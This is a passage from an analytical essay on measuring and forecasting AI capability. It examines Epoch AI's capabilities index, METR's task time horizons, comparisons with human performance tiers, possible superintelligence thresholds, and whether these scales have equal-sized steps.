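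Real benchmarks also have different slopes. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, are equally difficult on the index. A model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models well, but as models improve, scores on it rise from near zero to near the maximum in about a year.

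The formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty rises by ten, or if they all double while the slopes halve. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a zero and a unit size, which it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scores look like IQ scores but aren't based on rank among people, so the size of the human population doesn't limit them, and the index has no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

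### A gain of 0.55 units a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Judging by the two models that anchor the published index, one unit on this scale equals about 24 points on the index.

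The fitting program did not use the models' release dates. When Ho and colleagues plotted the results by date, the highest capability had risen in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They repeated the calculation a hundred times with random benchmarks removed and got a median of 0.54.

They also checked whether companies had inflated the trend by training for well-known tests. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that AI companies report than on similar ones they don't report. The gap equals about eleven weeks of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large.

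A gain of 0.55 units says little about what a model can do, so Ho and colleagues converted capability into a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon using about 60 per cent of the models that had both measurements, then tested it on the rest. The fit had an R² of 0.85, which means that capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in log horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 0.62. The resulting formula is:

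*time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)*

Every additional 0.19 units doubles the horizon. At 0.55 units a year, it doubles about every four months.

Extending the trend for three years gave Ho and colleagues a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028. They converted this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives something different:

*e^(3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58) ≈ 115,000 minutes ≈ 1,900 hours*

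Both ends of the interval match the formula, at capabilities of 4.0 and 4.66, if a week has 168 hours, so the weeks must be calendar weeks. But 1,900 hours is only about 11 calendar weeks, and the central figure of 17 would require a capability of about 4.5. In 40-hour working weeks, the natural unit for human work, 1,900 hours is 48 weeks, or nearly a year of work. A reader who takes "17 weeks" to mean working weeks would think the forecast was for 680-hour tasks, which the trend reaches about six months earlier.

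The conversion also assumes that the line relating capability to horizon continues far beyond the models used to fit it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from the index with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason to treat the number of hours as a rough conversion that is less reliable than the forecast of 4.4.

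Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive because it ignores what causes the trend. They used the same scores to estimate the effect of one cause, better algorithms, which they found cut the compute needed to train a model of a given capability about sixfold each year, though their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The sixfold estimate is twice the rate in the data Crox used to correct Cotra's forecast. If training compute did not grow, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year, and capability would reach 4.4 in about 2031 instead of 2028.

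### How the trend has held up

Ho and colleagues found that the index's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their detection method isn't reliable on its own, since it also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

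Epoch AI now fits separate lines to the two kinds of model. The record rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length and by 14 points a year among those that do. Extending the older line to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but the record that month was 174.

| Record holder | Released | Index score | Reasoning-model trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
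| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 168 |

Only the last two rows test the forecast, because Epoch AI fitted the line to models released up to June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell on the line. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) with a score that the line doesn't reach until April 2027. That score was just inside Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for mid-November, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1.

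Both results are easy to overinterpret. In late August the record was still 162.5, about two and a half points below the line, and someone checking then could have reported a slowdown. The scores are also uncertain. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives each model a range of plausible scores. For Claude Fable 5, the 90 per cent range covers more than six points, or over five months of progress. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected a higher record than the straight line implies. In a snapshot that seems to predate Fable 5.2, they gave a 73 per cent chance to a record of 170 or more by the end of the year, when the line would be just under 170.

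The record also mixes companies whose progress sped up at different times. Nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, points out that the acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models improved at their old pace until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Because Anthropic had been slightly faster to begin with, it caught up and took the lead. On this reading, each company sped up once, probably when it adopted large-scale training for reasoning, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice.

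If Nostalgebraist is right, the record score will rise at Anthropic's pace, somewhat faster than 14 points a year, for as long as Anthropic leads, but it will not accelerate further. Others attribute the later speed-up to AI doing a growing share of AI research, in which case the pace should keep rising. Anthropic's own version of the index has been used as evidence for this view. The two explanations fit the scores up to November 2026 about equally well.

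### One factor or several

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, and Ho and colleagues say plainly that this is false. They wanted to find out how well the simplest version would work. It works quite well, accounting for about 86 per cent of the variation in their scores. (A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fits as well as the S-curve, so the size of a unit partly depends on an assumption, an objection discussed later.)

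Earlier studies had found similar patterns. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a few underlying components explained much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. Within a family of similar models, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Other studies between 2023 and 2025 reduced long lists of scores to a few broad skills, such as reasoning, language modelling and following instructions.

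These results count against the previous section's claim that AI has no general factor. But a common factor is easy to find in a sample that runs from 2023 to 2025. Newer models had more compute, more data and better training than older ones, so they did better on nearly everything, and this alone would make scores on unrelated tests rise together. Spearman's schoolchildren did not differ in this way. There is weaker evidence that the factor still predicts scores among models of the same generation, which is a harder test.

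Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data in 2025 with principal component analysis, a technique for finding the fewest independent patterns that explain a set of scores. Two patterns explained most of the variation. One was close to the general index. He called the other "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were often strong at programming but weak at mathematics and understanding images.

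Ho and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Companies evidently choose what to train for, and a single capability score averages over the resulting differences.

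Newer models show the same pattern. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind overall but scored 167 for software. Astra's six-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress, which would hardly matter in a ten-year forecast.

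The index is a worse guide to practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results against what Epoch expects of its employees. None met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level at the top of the index. The tasks were few and came from one employer, but if two models with similar index scores differ this much at a real job, the benchmarks must fail to measure something that matters there.

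### People on the same scale

To give the numbers a human meaning, researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the data as though they were AI models. They collected published human results on the same benchmarks and sorted them into tiers, then let the formula estimate each tier's capability:

| Tier | Capability | When AI passed it, or would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
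| Skilled generalist, educated but outside their field | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Almost reached in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (95% interval May 2027 to March 2028) |

The best model in their data was GPT-5, at 2.81. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, the best score would gain the remaining 1.72 units by about autumn 2028, a year later than the lab forecast. The lab used the three best models at each date and found a steeper trend.

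Most tiers were based on two to four results. The top performer tier on the technical benchmarks consisted of two people. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent on a mathematics test, and the best player on GeoBench, which tests the ability to recognise places in photographs, also scored 90. The forecast for October 2027 therefore depends on two people's scores.

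The hierarchy in the table also appeared only after the researchers removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as common-sense questions and simple visual puzzles. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. This happened because ordinary people had taken mostly these easier tests, and the formula gives a lot of credit for passing tests that AI models fail. Experts had taken mostly hard science tests, on which nobody scored as well. Because the order of difficulty differs between people and AI models, one scale cannot measure both.

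In September 2026 the lab replaced the single capability with four. Each benchmark now draws on the four abilities to different degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted scores that the researchers had held back far better than the one-ability version did. They named each ability after looking at the benchmarks that depended on it most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI at the end of August 2026 | Forecast |
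|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles, predicting simple physics from pictures | Probably above the average human | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, research mathematics | Probably above every tier | None needed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects | About level with the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
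| Legacy question answering | Older tests that AI has nearly mastered | Unknown, because nobody ran them on the best models | None |

The dates are much less certain than they look. The table of scores for every model and human tier on every benchmark was only 6 per cent full, with an average of six scores for each model or tier. With so little data, repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities. To make the runs agree, the researchers had to assume that experts were at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last.

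Even then, four of the ten runs gave a different answer. They identified the same four abilities as the other six and fitted the scores equally well, but they put the human tiers much lower on agentic tasks, so AI would soon pass all of them. They also put the tiers higher on fluid intelligence, which left the best models still below the average human. The dates in the table come from the six runs that agreed, but that does not give them a 60 per cent probability, because the split between runs depends on how the program searches as well as on what the data support.

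Later results give some support to the majority on fluid intelligence. In September GPT-6 Astra completed most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median human tester. A model that was worse than the average human at such problems would be unlikely to do that. For agentic tasks, where the tiers rest on only a handful of measurements, the researchers propose testing more people.

The success of the four-ability version also doesn't show how many factors are needed to describe differences among AI models, because the researchers fitted people and models together. Much of the improvement may come from describing how people differ from machines. Epoch AI's single index could still be adequate for comparing one model with another.

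### What score would mean superintelligence

Epoch AI has not marked any point on its index as AGI or superintelligence, so forecasters who want to predict when either will arrive have to choose their own threshold. The human tiers are the obvious place to look for one.

Passing the highest human tier in one field is too low a threshold for superintelligence. In the lab's four-ability version, every model since 2023 outscores all the human tiers on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but the models of 2023 were clearly not superintelligent scientists. The lab says this is because the tests mostly reward knowing a little about every branch of science. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry, highly educated people from other fields scored 22 per cent, less than they would have got by guessing. Even specialists scored only 43 per cent on a chemistry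 test, while the best model scored 81 per cent.

A forecaster could instead require AI to pass the top tier on every ability, which is closer to the definition's "virtually all domains". The latest date in the lab's forecast is mid-2028, for passing top performers on fluid intelligence. But just passing the top tier would not be enough, because superintelligence has to greatly exceed the best people.

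The AI Futures Project's rule from the opening section supplies a margin of twice the gap between the median professional and the best humans. On the lab's single scale, taking the domain expert as the median professional gives:

*4.53 + 2 × (4.53 − 2.54) = 8.51*

AI would reach this level in about 2036 if it started from GPT-5's score of 2.81 and gained 0.55 units a year. If the skilled generalist represents the median professional, the threshold rises to 10.51 and the date moves to about 2039. Nobody has published these dates as a forecast, and they are unreliable. The top performer's score is based on two people, and an error of one unit in it would move the threshold by three units and the date by more than five years.

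A system so far above people would also be hard to measure in practice. Epoch AI gives a model an index score only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10 and 90 per cent, because results outside that range are poor evidence of how capable it is. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a superintelligence that scored above 90 per cent on all of them would get no index score until someone wrote harder ones.

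## Intelligence as the length of task a system can finish

A time horizon is easier to grasp than a score on Epoch AI's index because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, whereas a score of 174 on the index means nothing without other models' scores for comparison. METR, which devised the measure, usually reports time horizons at a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore finishes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

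Forecasters quickly adopted the measure. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and people often post the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many office workers.

### Timing people, then testing machines

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three suites:

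| Suite | Tasks | Time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA, single steps in a programmer's day | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST, mostly software, machine learning and security problems | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench, research problems in machine learning | 7 | 8 hours each |

One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four files, and the answer is "run.sh". One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing code for graphics chips.

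METR's human testers, professionals with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR averaged the times of only the successful attempts, using a method that limits the effect of one very slow person. Its researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, with software that let it run commands and edit files.

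The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

*chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

Here t is the time a person needs and σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section. The fit gives the model's horizon h and the steepness β. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50 per cent. METR bases the difficulty of a task on the time people need, whereas Epoch AI's index infers the difficulty of a benchmark from the scores of AI models.

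The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. For example, a hypothetical model might have a 50 per cent horizon of one hour and an 80 per cent horizon of 12 minutes. For this model, the second column below follows METR's curve. The third follows *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which proposes that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute.

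| Time a person needs | METR's curve | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The two curves have the same horizon, but their success rates for a full day's work differ more than thirtyfold. A 50 per cent horizon therefore gives little indication of how often a model will complete much longer tasks, or of how reliable it is on short ones. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure success rates such as 95 per cent with any confidence.

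### The seven-month doubling

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over those six years. A revised version of their paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240. The 80 per cent horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

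"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" compares records of failed attempts to see what had improved. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Better reasoning and tool use also contributed to the improvement.

They then extended the line to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful to a company after about that long, so an AI system with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide that covered measurement error but not a possible change in the trend. Progress already seemed to them faster in 2024 and early 2025, and they wrote that on this faster trend the month-long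 horizon could come in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster trend because they had only seven leading models from that period.

### New tasks, new trends

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released that January, raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then measured some of the same models again:

| Model | Horizon on the 2025 tasks | Horizon on the January 2026 tasks |
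|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The oldest model's horizon fell and the newer models' horizons rose, so the trend line became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

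Within weeks the new suite was also too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. On the coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

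Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement and nobody can check an answer quickly. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says the staff considered none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

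### Whether the 2025 projection was too slow

It was. Starting from one hour in March 2025, each trend implies a different horizon twenty months later:

| Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (all models from 2019 to 2025) | 7 hours |
| 143 days (models of 2024) | 19 hours |
| *Reported by METR* | *up to 27 hours* |

The best public models can finish tasks almost four times as long as the main projection implied. The faster trend, which Kwa and colleagues mentioned but did not trust, was much closer to the actual result. If the current pace continues, the horizon will reach one month in about September 2027, nearly two years before their central estimate.

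Forecasters who knew all this still found the next step hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The seven-month trend implied a little under 20 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts were much too conservative, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. With less than a month of the year left, METR's published figure is 27 hours, so her first guess looks more accurate than her revised one.

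However, the rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies that the horizon doubled in about eight months, while METR estimates 3.6 months. Working backwards from 27 hours at METR's rate gives a little over four hours for February, which is below the range METR gave for Opus 4.6. Either the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high or the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length. Joining figures from different versions of the suite into one line would therefore be misleading.

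### Which length would count as superintelligence

With METR's latest figures, the formula for exponential growth gives a date for any length of task:

*months from November 2026 = 3.6 × log₂(threshold / 27 hours)*

For a working month, this is 3.6 × log₂(167 / 27) = 3.6 × 2.63, or about 9.5 months. The last row below uses Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence, which is 200,000 years of work if the group of experts has 20,000 members.

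| Task length | At 3.6 months a doubling | At 7 months a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months, September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 100 working years | 46 months, autumn 2030 | spring 2034 |
| 200,000 working years | 86 months, early 2034 | late 2040 |

A hundred working years is about 1,200 times as long as a working month, but at the current pace systems would reach the hundred-year horizon only three years after the one-month horizon. The date depends more on the pace than on which of these horizons is chosen, since a return to a seven-month doubling time would delay the hundred-year horizon by more than three and a half years.

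None of these rows is an accepted definition of AGI or superintelligence. The closest to one is the "one-month AGI" described by the researcher Richard Ngo, whom Kwa and colleagues cite. It would outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for the same task, and Ngo argued that it would be able to found companies and make scientific discoveries. But his definition covers all kinds of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is only for software.

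Human performance doesn't provide an obvious threshold either. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their human testers, the testers' horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task. By that standard, AI passed human level in 2025. The researchers thought the figure was artificially low because some testers lacked the right expertise and the payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving to another task. A better experiment would give a higher number, but that number would still depend on how the experimenters chose and paid the testers.

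The length of a task also reflects both its difficulty and the amount of work in it. Adding up a billion numbers would take a person decades, but a computer can do it in a second. Translating a thousand short documents takes a person a year, but each document is a separate job. Designing a new kind of engine may also take a year, but each month's work depends on what the engineers learned earlier. A system could manage the first two tasks and fail at the third, so its horizon would depend on which long tasks the testers picked.

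A task longer than about 80,000 hours, a forty-year career, is too long for one person, so the system has to be compared with a team. Such thresholds suit the stricter definitions of superintelligence, which refer to organisations, but nobody could measure them by timing people, as METR does. Timing three people on even one 2,000-hour task would take 6,000 hours of paid work, more than twice the hours METR's testers worked on the whole original suite.

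### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for a system that can do anything a person can do, given enough time. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate, however fast, is always finite. For such a system to exist by a particular date, the time between doublings would have to shrink.

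A second version of the argument is that later doublings of task length require fewer new skills, so an AI system should get through them faster. Going from a one-minute task to a two-hour one requires learning to plan, check one's work and recover from mistakes, but someone who can run a one-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a two-year project.

Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and that each one after it is 10 per cent shorter than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

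*3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months*

If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. At 5 per cent the date would be November 2032, and at 20 per cent it would be May 2028. The forecast therefore requires an accurate figure for the shrinkage, which is hard to estimate from early data. With a shrinkage of 10 per cent, the horizon reaches a working month after 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 under steady doubling, and METR's error bars are much wider than that difference.

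The AI Futures Project used such a curve in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a reader pointed out that the curve put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes in August. By the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was 320 minutes at 50 per cent success, for Claude Opus 4.5. Given the usual gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, that suggests an 80 per cent horizon of roughly an hour. This version of the curve was too steep, though a less steep one could still be right.

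A single change of pace when companies began training models to reason would explain the doubling times about as well as steady acceleration would. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put them at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks like steady acceleration. But METR's January tasks gave 89 days for models since 2024, and the November update gave 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The tasks differ, so the longer November figure isn't evidence of a slowdown, but the doubling times did not obviously keep shrinking.

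The first step of the infinite-horizon argument is weak. METR counts only successful human attempts, and fewer than half of the attempts at its longer tasks succeeded. A machine exactly as good as METR's testers would therefore fail most of those tasks and have a finite horizon. A defender can reply that people would finish such tasks if they had enough time and patience. That may be true, but nobody has tested it on tasks that take a century. If AGI means a system as good as an ordinary employee, a finite horizon may be enough, and steady doubling will reach any finite horizon.

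*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that for AI models the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. This counts against the argument about skills, because progress over that range did not get easier as tasks got longer. But that argument is mostly about tasks that take months or years, and the data can't yet be used to test it at those lengths.

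The argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential gives no date for the change, and companies may run short of money for ever larger training runs before it happens. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written early in 2026, predicted that the pace would probably fall back that year or the next. It attributed much of the recent speed to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. That expansion has to slow once this kind of training uses a large share of a company's computing. In November 2026 METR still found tenfold growth a year, so the prediction has yet to come true.

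### Tasks tidier than real work

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are too clean. Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed how the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be precise. No other people or AI systems interfere, the surroundings don't change unless the model changes them, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole attempt. Automatic scoring also makes the tasks resemble those that companies use to train their models by reinforcement learning.

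METR responded by grading the longer tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks, as the critics would expect, but they improved at about the same rate on these as on the less messy ones. A constant handicap would only delay the forecast date. If the horizon on messy work were ten times shorter but also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach any given length a year later.

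But even the messiest tasks in that comparison were scored automatically, so the result doesn't cover work that only an expert can judge. METR added some work of that kind in November, and models did poorly on it. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration it found in 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" in a year is real progress on one such task, but two verdicts are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

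### How accurate the hours are

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its suite includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026 the suite had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to thirteen months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the estimate was, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

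Kwa and colleagues argued that these errors affect the trend much less than they affect each model's estimated horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the slope barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports this argument. It allowed for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that no tester had finished. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

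METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the estimated doubling time would change as models reached them. The January revision is another reason for caution, because changing the tasks was enough to shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

METR now also uses other evidence. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, relying mainly on an exercise in training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

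A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors, like those timed on the test tasks, make a few real repairs to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers'. If the ratio from this small sample holds for longer tasks, a task that METR rates at 27 hours would take an employee who knows the project about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. An employer deciding whether to replace that employee would care about the employee's time rather than the contractor's.

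### From software tests to other work

METR never claimed that its horizons apply outside software and research engineering. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon can differ by a large factor from one field to another. Some tasks that take a person seconds, such as judging how objects will move, have been hard for AI. The statistical reanalysis found that how long a task takes people is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but only for METR's tasks.

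The gap is large even within software companies. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam, whose comparison appeared in the previous section, finds that the gap is widening. He estimates that the best models at the start of September should have had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate. This implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

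That ratio overstates METR's error, because Naam's 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index. METR itself reports 27 hours at 50 per cent success, which would be roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80 per cent, or 20 to 35 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from employees asking for tasks that nobody could have done. METR makes sure that a person can complete every task in its suite, but employees have no reason to check whether a task is possible before they ask for it.

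If the ratio stayed at 20 to 35, real work would trail METR's tests by about a year and a half, and the dates in the table above would be that much later. Naam's data from June to October suggest that the ratio is growing, though four months of figures from one company are too few to tell. If it is growing, the delay is growing too, and METR's doubling time is too short for real work.

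## Whether a step on these scales is always the same size

METR's time horizon doubles every few months, while Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year in nearly a straight line. Both describe the same models over the same period, but progress looks explosive only on METR's graph. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know whether a step at the top of a scale represents the same gain in ability as an equal step at the bottom.

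### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew up the standard classification of scales in the 1940s, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists some of his examples. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The hardness scale for minerals puts diamond at 10 and corundum at 9, so diamond is harder, but the one-point gap doesn't measure how much harder. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

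To say that one model beats another, we need only an order. To say that progress is getting faster, we have to compare the size of two gains. Suppose that the best system's invented scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years, and that these numbers carry no information except their order. Squaring them or taking their square roots then loses nothing:

| Version of the scores | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Progress looks |
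|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | steady |
| Squared | 100 | 400 | 900 | 1,600 | faster each year |
| Square root | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | slower each year |

The claim that capability grows exponentially also requires at least an interval scale, because it means each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's. The claim that one system is twice as capable as another requires a true zero as well.

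The type of scale depends on what the number is supposed to measure. In *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, Ballou (2009) points out that the number of correct answers on a test is a valid count, but that it does not measure a pupil's knowledge in equal steps if some questions are harder than others. Similarly, METR can properly say that a horizon has doubled, because hours have a true zero, but this does not show that ability has doubled.

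### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability* (August 2026) that no existing measure of AI has steps that each represent the same increase in capability. In his view, a score is only loosely related to the ability we care about. A maths test, for example, measures how well someone answers maths questions, which is not quite the same as how good they are at maths. The score is still enough for ranking, since a person who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better than one who gets four. But we wouldn't conclude that the first person is 50 per cent better at maths.

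His next premise is that the index gets its step sizes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two, because the curve has that shape. We can see how much depends on this by replacing every capability C and difficulty D with *e* raised to that power. The formula becomes:

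*score = C′ / (C′ + D′), where C′ = e^C and D′ = e^D*

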